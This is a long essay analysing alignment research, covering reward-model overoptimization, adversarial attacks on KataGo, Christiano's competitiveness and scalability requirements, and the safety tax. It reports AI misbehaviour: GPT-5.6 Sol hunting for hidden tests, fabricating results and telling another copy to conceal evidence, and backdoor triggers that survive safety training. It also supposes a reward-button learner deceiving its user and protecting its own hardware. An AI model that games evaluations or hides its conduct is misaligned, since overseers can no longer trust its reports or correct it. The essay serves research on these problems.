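Larger proxies withstood optimization better, with β falling smoothly and the peak gold reward rising as their size increased. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance whatever their size. The size of the policy seemed to matter less, since policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance. This suggests that a more capable policy may not exploit a given evaluator faster, but two sizes are limited evidence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects published results on how alignment changes with scale, lists evidence that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards, earning more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker agents.

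A common safeguard penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty improved the gold reward no more than stopping training early did, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings. Gao and colleagues also estimated, but did not test, the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Splitting the same distance into *k* rounds should add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward, if α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise describes retraining as a way to slow over-optimization whose gains shrink with each round. It adds that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily more robust.

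The 2022 paper found no tidy law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of *K*, the average gain in true reward is at most

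σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The best of *m* independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean when *m* is large. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, so even a method that uses the data perfectly can do little better than choose the best of those. The KL budget *K* limits the choice in a similar way. Once *K* exceeds roughly log(*pM*), further optimization has no more information to use and may exploit errors instead.

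More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. With *p* = 1, doubling the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion. To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

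The evidence for slow growth is good, but it barely distinguishes that formula from others. Plain log *M* explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and a statistical test could not separate the two, though tests on the larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured the square root. The theory also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and the experiment tested them on answers they had never seen. The fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the theory's explanation of it. The experiment used no human labels, and it reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning.

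Some changes to training reduce the damage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* replaces the single proxy with several and optimizes a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits one model's mistake then gains little unless the other models share it. In a setup modelled on the 2022 one, this reduced over-optimization under both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues also cite later work finding that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

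These measurements are averages, which can stay high despite rare disasters. A theorem about the worst case is discouraging. Call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Some policy can therefore always exploit an imperfect proxy, though the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find it.

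### Superhuman Go programs and their adversaries

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these failures come from weak models and will disappear as AI becomes more capable. It attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go should favour the defender, because the attacker can only place stones or pass. KataGo had also learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed easy exploits. Like Christiano's 2018 benchmark, it combines a policy, a value function and Monte Carlo tree search, but its reward comes from the rules of Go.

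The researchers trained an adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to its weights. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

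They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a new adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate drops only just before the capture, sometimes a single move before. At 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of the tree search), KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

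The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. Training it took a lot of computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, but a person can reuse its strategy with little effort. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The exploit carried over to other programs. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and human players have used the strategy against several more.

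Under the security definition given earlier, these results measure how often an attacker with a stated budget can produce a bad input. They show that a system can play excellently on average and still lose nearly every game that the attacker steers. KataGo's losses come from misjudging a position, a kind of incompetence that Christiano's requirement permits, rather than from turning against its users. The results matter more for the value and reward functions in his benchmark, where a search could exploit a confident misjudgment. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

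### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that contained the ring. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits of search per move. After the adversary was trained further, though, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

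In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer to see whether the old design was to blame for KataGo's vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

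| Defence | Type of attack | Search visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
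| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

New attacks beat every defence. Most are variations on the ring, which a human player can learn to recognise after a short explanation. The exception is an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives its opponent two stones, then cannot make the capture it needs because the rules forbid repeating a position. Convolutional networks can't be the cause, since the vision transformer failed too. The researchers suspected that the cause was self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

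The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 network falls to 27% when KataGo uses 65,536 visits. The new attacker that beat the nine-round defence had used less than 5% of the defender's computation, but it won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways to find attacks might let a defender learn to resist many more. The researchers thought a fully robust Go program might be possible, probably with significant changes to its design.

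The evidence from language models is more mixed. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models trained with human feedback became harder for testers to break as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. Other results in the same collection show either no relation between size and resistance to attack within model families, or that it takes fewer examples in a prompt to break larger models. Hidden triggers for bad behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models, and training against attacks sometimes taught a model to hide its trigger.

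Newer training methods can greatly reduce the success rates of attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model together, so that the defender keeps facing new attacks. This cut the success rate of PAIR, an established attack that writes readable prompts to get a model to comply with harmful requests, from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which does not aim for readable prompts, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% an earlier defence had achieved. These attacks adapt to the defended model, so the result is better evidence about the worst case than a test on a fixed list of prompts would be. But 7.2% is far above the very small ε that the security definition requires, and the Go defences also looked strong until somebody trained a new attacker. The experiment covered harmful requests from outside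 and did not measure reward hacking.

### The argument from vulnerable helpers

FAR AI, which conducted much of the Go research, had argued more broadly in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, its 2023 essay on main systems and their helpers, that if nearly all learned systems are exploitable, alignment plans that rely on helpers inherit the helpers' weaknesses. The essay said that, to the best of FAR AI's knowledge, no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood an attack by someone with ample resources.

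They offered a table of risk ratings, which they labelled subjective. It rates training on a learned reward model as high risk, along with using AI to help people judge difficult work. Such help may stop the main system from fooling a person, but it doesn't stop the system from finding something that fools both the person and the assisting AI. Imitating human demonstrations is rated low to medium risk, but it stops at about human performance. Repeatedly amplifying an imitator is rated medium risk. They thought this could steer the imitator away from questions likely to make it fail, though one bad answer might spread through the rest of the work.

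Their forecasts were also personal judgments. They gave a 20% chance that people will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will solve it afterwards and 35% that they never will. They set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that nobody can practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could always trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade.

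The essay relies partly on its authors' own Go results, so the two are not independent evidence. The reward-model experiments support its central point, because a policy trained on a helper's score ended up exploiting the helper. They also suggest that stopping early or improving the helper can limit the damage. FAR AI acknowledged that greater capability often improves robustness and that present systems may be vulnerable mainly because they are incompetent. It was most interested in alignment methods that would still work when a helper fails, which it considered neglected.

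### Cheating on tests in 2026

By 2026, testers were finding that capable models exploited the tests used to evaluate them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol sometimes looked for the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

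The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data left. METR considered none of these measurements robust. Its other evidence suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

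The episode shows that a trained model may pursue a score where nobody wants it to, which makes the score hard to interpret. It doesn't add data to the 2022 curves, because METR's tasks are not a reward model used in training. The behaviour was not confined to METR's tests. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges cheating on tasks and fabricated research results in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

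Deciding what counts as cheating can be difficult. METR thought the wording of its instructions and prompts might affect how often models cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for cheating, includes games of chess and Go that an agent must win from a favourable position. The benchmark presents the opponent as another model's agent, but a strong game engine actually chooses the moves. The instructions don't explicitly forbid the agent from getting an engine's help, but doing so defeats the stated purpose of testing how well the agent itself plays.

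METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the same monitoring would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which might have taught the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR thinks tests before release cannot establish whether a model with fewer recorded incidents is behaving better or evading detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

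## The competitiveness requirement and its accounting of costs

Christiano's competitiveness requirement concerns how much people must give up to make a useful machine safe, since a useless one is trivially safe. Ideally they would give up nothing, and an aligned AI would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means.

### What counts as a cost

Some costs of alignment are direct expenses. An aligned system may need more computation, perhaps because a second model checks its answers, or more data, because people have to judge thousands of its decisions. Christiano also counted engineering that must be redone for each field. If specialists must write separate safeguards for medicine and law, the method will fall behind wherever nobody has done that work.

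The disadvantages of restrictions are harder to measure. A method might work only with certain kinds of model or training algorithm. This is no disadvantage while those are the best available, but the method's users fall behind as soon as somebody finds a better one. Other restrictions limit what the AI may do. In an interview, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a particular way and justifies the design with physics nobody understands. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

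Christiano proposed a crude common scale for efficiency and safety in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. Efficiency compares a system's cost with that of the most efficient system that can do the same task. Safety is the share of the system's output that its user can expect to keep, with the rest going to other ends. In the simplest version of the model, the user's gain is efficiency multiplied by safety.

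Suppose a perfectly safe system is half as efficient as the best system available, which diverts 20% of its output. For the same investment, the user gets 50 units from the safe system and 80 from the unsafe one, so a user who cares only about returns picks the unsafe one. Christiano noted that many futurists expect safety to be very close to 0 or 1, meaning that the user gets almost none of the output or almost all of it. If the efficient system has an 80% chance of being perfectly safe, its expected return is still 80 units, but the user accepts a 20% chance of losing everything.

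### A share that falls towards zero

Christiano's precise criterion is a little looser than "no cost". He would count an alignment strategy as a success if its additional costs were sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If an unaligned system costs *C* and aligning it costs a further *A*(*C*), the criterion is

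*A*(*C*)/*C* → 0 as *C* grows.

The table compares a method that costs 10√*C* with one that adds a flat 10%.

| Base cost | Extra cost at 10√*C* | Overhead | Extra cost at a flat 10% | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 10% |

The square-root method passes, although the amount spent on alignment keeps rising. The flat surcharge fails, and it would still fail at 1%.

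The criterion describes only the long run, so a method can pass it and still have a large overhead in practice. If alignment added *C* to the power 0.99 to a base cost of *C*, the percentage overhead would fall towards zero, but it would still be 87% at a base cost of 1,000,000 and would not reach 10% until the base cost was 10 to the power 100. A developer choosing a method for a real system would much prefer the flat surcharge.

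In an online exchange, Christiano explained that he wanted the recipe for turning a research programme's ingredients into an aligned analogue to add only sublinear effort and cost. He had first asked for a fixed amount of extra work, whatever the programme's size, but then decided that this requirement was too strong.

Christiano's critic pointed out that there might be a recipe for technique A and another for technique B, but none for a system that combines them. Christiano planned to get each technique working separately, and then the combinations that developers seemed likely to use. He expected that people who could handle A and B separately could often handle them together, though some combinations would bring new problems. His criterion depends heavily on how often this holds. Ten techniques form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if most pairs needed their own alignment work, that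 work could easily grow faster than the research it was meant to accompany.

### Whether a constant 10% would matter

Christiano did not believe that society needed to meet his criterion. He thought there was a good chance it could handle a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, though probably not a tenfold one. In *ai control on cheap*, an Arbital copy of another of his essays, he went further and suggested that aligned AI might be acceptable if it cost 10% more than unaligned AI, or maybe even twice as much.

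The size of the gap matters because profits can be reinvested. Christiano estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage in the world at the time would multiply its owners' relative influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. At the upper end, their relative influence would double every year, so a group that started with a thousandth of everyone else's resources would match them in ten years.

A 10% advantage compounds much more slowly. If the economy keeps growing at its present pace, with ordinary investments growing by 4% a year and unaligned ones by 4.4%, the unaligned investors gain about 4% on everyone else in a decade and need about 180 years to double their relative wealth. If AI raised ordinary growth to 100% a year and unaligned investments grew by 110%, the doubling would take about 14 years. A 10% advantage that hardly matters today could therefore matter a good deal in an economy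 that AI has greatly accelerated, which is where unaligned investors would have it.

Christiano made an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which one project's AI becomes radically superhuman within days or weeks. Unless a rival was close behind, the project might tolerate an AI ten times less efficient than it could have been, because taking over the world in ten weeks would work as well as taking it over in one. He thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely.

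### Why Christiano still aimed for zero

A 10% overhead would probably be acceptable, so a criterion that rejects it needs some defence. Christiano's main argument was that people can tell when a method is plausibly competitive but can hardly tell *how* uncompetitive an uncompetitive one is. If an alignment method forbids a particular way of training, it clearly gives up some competitiveness. To know how much, we would have to know what developers could have built with the forbidden technique, including things nobody has thought of yet. As with security, a strict standard guards against overly optimistic guesses. Christiano suspected that many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies would prove completely impractical. He also thought that a method that works with every technique people can foresee is more likely to work with techniques they can't.

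This is a good reason to distrust confident estimates of small costs, but a weaker reason to avoid costly methods early in research. One commenter suggested aiming first for an aligned AI that could use far more training data or computation than the benchmark. If researchers failed even at that, they would have fairly strong evidence that a competitive version was impossible or beyond them.

Christiano's own work gives the suggestion some support. He observed that an aligned system only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart could oversee the training of an efficient one. Its slowness would then slow training but not each later decision. On this view, an uncompetitive solution might be close to a competitive one.

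### How supervision could become cheap

Christiano argued that making AI aligned could add almost no overhead, using the example of an approval-directed agent, which chooses the actions its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer provides training data by rating only a sample of the agent's decisions. Once trained, the agent acts immediately, with no added overhead from oversight.

Such an agent will do as well as one that cares directly about what people want if its training scores capture everything it can tell about what people want. Let *A*(*a*) be the overseer's score for an action *a*, and let *V*(*a*) be the action's true value to people. The condition is

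E[*A*(*a*) | *e*] = E[*V*(*a*) | *e*]

for every action *a* and any evidence *e* available to the agent, where E means the expected value. The overseer may make mistakes, as long as the agent can't predict them. Christiano thought this realistic because the overseer has so many advantages. It might spend several hours on a decision the agent made in a minute, with hundreds of queries to AI assistants as powerful as the agent.

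Reviews of that kind are expensive, so he wanted them to be rare. In every trial, the agent would receive a cheap reward *R*, such as the money it earned. In a small fraction ε of trials, the overseer would also work out its score *A*, and the agent would receive a correction of (*A* − *R*)/ε. The average reward is then

*R* + ε × (*A* − *R*)/ε = *A*,

so the agent learns from the overseer's score even though the overseer is usually absent. For example, if *R* is 8, *A* is 6 and the overseer reviews 1% of trials, the correction is −200. Averaged over all trials, it lowers the reward by 2, as it should.

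The drawback is that the reward is noisy. In this example its standard deviation is about 20, ten times the difference the agent is supposed to learn. The noise shrinks if *R* is already close to *A*, so Christiano suggested training another model to predict the overseer's score and using its prediction as *R*. In his 2017 talk, he also listed semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve. Learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones would let the agent learn more from each review.

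Whether this meets his criterion depends on how many reviews a more powerful system needs. Suppose each review costs 100 times as much as an ordinary trial, and learning what people approve of takes 10,000 reviews. The reviews would double the cost of a training run of a million trials but add only 1% to a run of 100 million. Christiano expected the overhead to shrink in roughly this way because he thought the number of reviews would depend on how complicated human preferences are rather than on how hard the task is. If the overseer instead had to review 1% of trials, the reviews would double the cost of a run of any size.

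He argued that the need to handle adversarial errors limits how rare reviews can become. The need for training data might not set this limit, since an agent with a good model of the world might predict the overseer's verdicts from very little data. Security and competitiveness conflict here because rarer reviews save money but leave more decisions on which a system could misbehave undetected.

For the 2018 benchmark, the argument would require an overseer that understands a predicted sequence of events at least as well as the benchmark's policy does, and reviews would have to remain a small part of training. The benchmark's tree search also scores imagined futures while it runs, so training would have to compress the overseer's slow judgments into a reward function about as fast as the original. ALBA, a bootstrapping proposal, raises similar questions about the resources needed for supervision.

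One critic found it implausible that amplification, made safe by methods such as adversarial training, verification and transparency, could keep up with developers who place no safety restrictions on the models they search. Christiano agreed that all of these methods felt very difficult but said he had seen no convincing deal-breakers.

### Competition from a less cautious organisation

His other argument for competitiveness was that nobody can safely adopt a costly method alone. Suppose the owners of his profit-seeking autonomous organisation recognise the danger and require people to approve its important decisions. A rival with the same algorithm skips the approvals, acts faster and reinvests the extra profit. The rival's owners may do this without wishing anyone harm, because they want higher returns or think the danger is exaggerated.

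Human approval also becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper. A $10 human review adds 10% to the cost of a decision when the AI's part costs $100, but 1,000% once the AI's part falls to $1. Christiano concluded that efficient systems would eventually have to run with almost no human labour.

He considered a world in which everyone agrees to deploy only handicapped systems that people can control. Anyone could gain an economic advantage by skimping on the agreement, and some people might actually prefer a world dominated by AI. If the unrestricted systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could rapidly overtake the honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought people could probably handle it, but with a significant risk of trouble, which would be higher if progress were fast or the political situation tense.

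Self-interest should restrain some of this, because when an organisation escapes control, its owners lose control of it too. But Christiano expected the most efficient systems to be built by whoever would accept the largest risk of catastrophe. If nine developers out of ten judge a system too dangerous to build, the tenth, who is the most likely to have underestimated the danger, builds it. Adding developers makes this worse even if their judgment is as good on average.

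### What safety training costs today

Researchers have begun to measure one of the ways alignment can make a model less competitive, a loss of general ability that they call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Safety in this work mostly means refusing harmful requests. That is narrower than alignment in Christiano's sense, since a model could refuse every such request and still pursue goals its developers never intended.

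In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They took a model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. Of the two datasets they used, DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and SafeChain has much longer reasoning.

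| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Share of harmful questions that got harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain preserved most of the model's accuracy but left far more harmful answers. A developer under competitive pressure would find SafeChain much easier to accept, which is the kind of compromise Christiano feared. Training on either dataset took at most 15 minutes on eight processors, so a developer who counted only computation would have missed almost all of the loss of competitiveness.

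The same data can affect models very differently. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of another 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, by only about 1 percentage point on a test of PhD-level questions. A third model lost 8 points on that test and gave slightly more harmful answers after the training. On smaller reasoning models, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that SafeChain cut accuracy on mathematics tests by roughly 20%, even with extra reasoning examples in the training data. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 1-point loss would have been a poor guide to how much the next model would lose, which supports Christiano's doubts about estimating costs in advance.

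Researchers disagree over whether the loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as inevitable, stating that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence justifies measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The second view seems better supported, because several methods have reduced the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and introduces another that refines the safety data and largely preserves reasoning scores.

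The boldest claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say their method effectively eliminates the tax in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They train on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step they calculate a gradient *s* for safety and a gradient *r* for reasoning, which give the directions of change that would improve each. If the two conflict, so that their inner product *s*·*r* is negative, they replace *s* with

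*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

This removes the part of the safety update that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected update is (0, 2). The safety training still moves the model by 2 along the second direction but no longer pushes it backwards along the first.

The mathematics guarantees only that a sufficiently small step won't worsen performance on the reasoning examples that went into *r*. Sun and colleagues choose the examples that conflict least with the safety update, to preserve more of that update. The guarantee therefore excludes the examples that conflict most, where a developer would most want to prevent a loss of performance. The method also needs reasoning data alongside the safety data, one language model to write guidelines for each prompt, and another to grade repeated answers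 against them, so it replaces some of the lost performance with extra computation and engineering.

None of this yet tests Christiano's criterion, which concerns a trend. Lost points on a test also can't be compared directly with a share of resources. One way to convert them would be to measure how much additional training an aligned model needs to recover its old score. Repeating this for several sizes of the same model, all trained with the same method, would show whether that amount falls as a share of total training as models grow.

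*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to general capabilities. Its proposed technique adds synthetic data to the existing training mix, needs no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on capabilities. Anthropic says researchers' time limits the search for fixes to alignment failures, since people must propose each fix, run the experiment and check that the fix generalises without eroding general capability. This labour also counts under Christiano's criterion, although a test score doesn't measure it.

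### Paying the cost by agreement

An obvious objection to the competitiveness requirement is that societies often make people pay for safety. If a regulation or agreement binds every developer, careful developers are not at a disadvantage to careless ones. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety. They treat this as a collective action problem, in which each company gains by underinvesting though all would do better if none did, and look for ways to make cooperation more likely.

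Christiano agreed that society would be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, but argued that a larger loss makes agreement harder to reach and keep, so researchers should make it as small as they can. If unsafe systems were only modestly more efficient, he thought, regulators would need to hinder unsafe projects only very slightly, and action by the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough. Researchers' preference for working on projects they consider beneficial might close a small gap without any law. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, countries would have to act together, and a country that held its industry back might be overtaken by a less prudent one. He said he would be surprised if international coordination were strong enough to prevent that.

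This makes technical and political work partial substitutes and affects which technical progress is most valuable. Christiano thought that raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% would do more good than raising it from 1% to 10%, although the second improvement is proportionally larger. Safe systems at 10% would probably still be too inefficient for any agreement to protect, and he saw little need to go from 90% to 100%.

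Christiano hoped that convincing evidence that a research programme's AI couldn't be aligned cheaply would make people more careful, even if it could be aligned at greater expense. His critic replied that people would assume there was some other way to build a competitive aligned AI. Christiano thought it would be enough if they either looked for that other way or accepted that the dangerous programme needed other safeguards. Another commenter doubted that anyone would find such a clear result, because aligned systems might just take more time and money to build for many messy reasons. If so, negotiators would have to argue over cost estimates, which Christiano had warned were unreliable.

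It is also uncertain how much investment and delay developers will accept voluntarily. In December 2022, Christiano predicted that alignment would make up 5–50% of AI developers' total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern about risk to delay AI by about three to six months if the signs of risk were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median scenario among those that go badly. Even a 5% share would fail his criterion if it stayed constant as AI grew. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who was debating him, expected 1–5% and thought it would be hard to distinguish alignment spending from money spent on saving face after a small accident.

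Others have set a weaker requirement. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, does not require a solution to let careful developers compete with extremely incautious ones, and he is willing to give up some of AI's benefits for safety. ARC, the research organisation Christiano represented in the 2022 debate, now hopes to train against deception and reward hacking with a "manageable alignment tax". Whether a tax is manageable depends partly on what competitors are doing, so a developer can't tell just by measuring its own systems.

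## The scalability requirement and the case for holding to it

Christiano's scalability requirement excludes alignment methods that stop being safe or competitive as AI improves. In 2017 he expected data, computers, model classes and optimization algorithms to keep improving, and he thought many approaches to alignment would stop working as they did. For example, an agent trained on an imperfect reward function will probably fail once it is sophisticated enough, unless the reward function becomes more sophisticated too.

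He described this as another extremely demanding requirement. It probably rules out every approach that relies on a hand-written reward function. He expected it to also rule out some subtler approaches, such as those in which a learner infers people's values from their behaviour but first needs engineers to supply detailed assumptions about those values.

### Scaling to what, and with how much extra work

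AI does not progress along a single scale of capability, so in his earlier essay Christiano thought a technique could meaningfully be called scalable only with respect to a particular kind of progress. Ideally a method would handle any kind, but in practice he wanted methods that could handle simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimization strategies, and richer classes of models that are easier to optimize over. He thought these were hard enough for the time being. Researchers who managed them could move on to techniques that are still impractical, and eventually to developments nobody has anticipated.

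A method can scale with one kind of progress and fail with another. Suppose developers check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before each answer. Faster computers let the model write more, but they also let a second model help with the reading, so the check might keep up. If researchers then invent models that reason without writing anything down, the check stops working. Christiano's scheme was limited in a similar way. He designed it for model-free reinforcement learning, and he noted on a slide of open problems from his 2017 talk that extending it to anything else would take more work.

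He did not ask for methods that work forever without modification, since very few algorithms can do that. He thought a technique would be great even if it made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy, or needed a constant amount of work to apply. He worried about techniques that depend on insights nobody has yet, or on an amount of work that is unknown or large compared with all AI research. The 1% allowance is looser than the criterion in his 2017 essay, which requires the share of resources spent on alignment to fall towards zero.

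### A learner that maximizes its reward perfectly

Reinforcement learning and supervised learning both produce systems that optimize an objective defined by explicit feedback, and better learning means optimizing that objective more effectively. This gave Christiano a convenient test. We can skip all the intermediate stages of progress and imagine a system that literally chooses the output with the highest reward. If *R*(*a*) is the reward for an output *a*, the system produces

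*a*\* = arg max *R*(*a*),

and we ask whether people would be happy with *a*\*. If they would not, then the scheme has been working only because present systems are too weak to find *a*\*.

The learned reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments fail this test. An engineer who uses such a model has to stop before true quality starts to fall. With real human preferences, there is no gold model to show where that point is, but the limiting test can be applied without knowing it.

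A scheme can pass the test and still be unsafe, because the test assumes that the trained system maximizes its reward, while a real policy may learn some other goal that happened to score well in training. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a given system will do harm. If Pope is right that networks trained on an objective almost never learn to maximize it, many real systems will never search for *a*\*. The test is best understood as a check on the reward, since it shows whether it would be good or bad for a system to get better at earning it.

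Christiano credited this way of thinking to MIRI and called it a great aspect of their methodology. MIRI's version was slightly broader because MIRI imagined a system optimized for any precisely defined objective, whether or not that objective came from feedback.

### The reward button and the imitated driver

The reward button from Christiano's party-planning example fails the scalability test. A weak learner gets the button pressed most easily by doing what the user asked, but a perfect maximizer would use whatever method was most reliable, honest or not.

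Christiano argues that this gets worse with progress because each improvement in learning helps the system more with its own ends than with the user's. If the learner's income depended on throwing profitable parties, it would apply its full abilities to them, and not just to making its plans look good. It would also be very good at protecting its own hardware so that the rewards kept coming. As learning improves, the gap Christiano was trying to close therefore widens, and the user must either accept that or keep doing more alignment work.

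The self-driving car that copies a human expert fails differently. It is scored on how closely its actions match those the expert would have taken, so a car that maximized its score perfectly would be a perfect copy of the expert. If the expert drives acceptably, so does the car, and its objective gives it no reason to deceive anyone. But it also keeps the expert's reaction time, however much its learning improves. If that reaction time is 300 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres before it responds. The copy therefore falls behind cars trained directly to drive well.

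So the button becomes unsafe as AI improves, while the copied driver stays about as safe but becomes uncompetitive. Scalability seems better thought of as a condition on the other two requirements than as a wholly separate one. Christiano's definition of the aligned analogue has the same structure.

### Yudkowsky's omnipotence test

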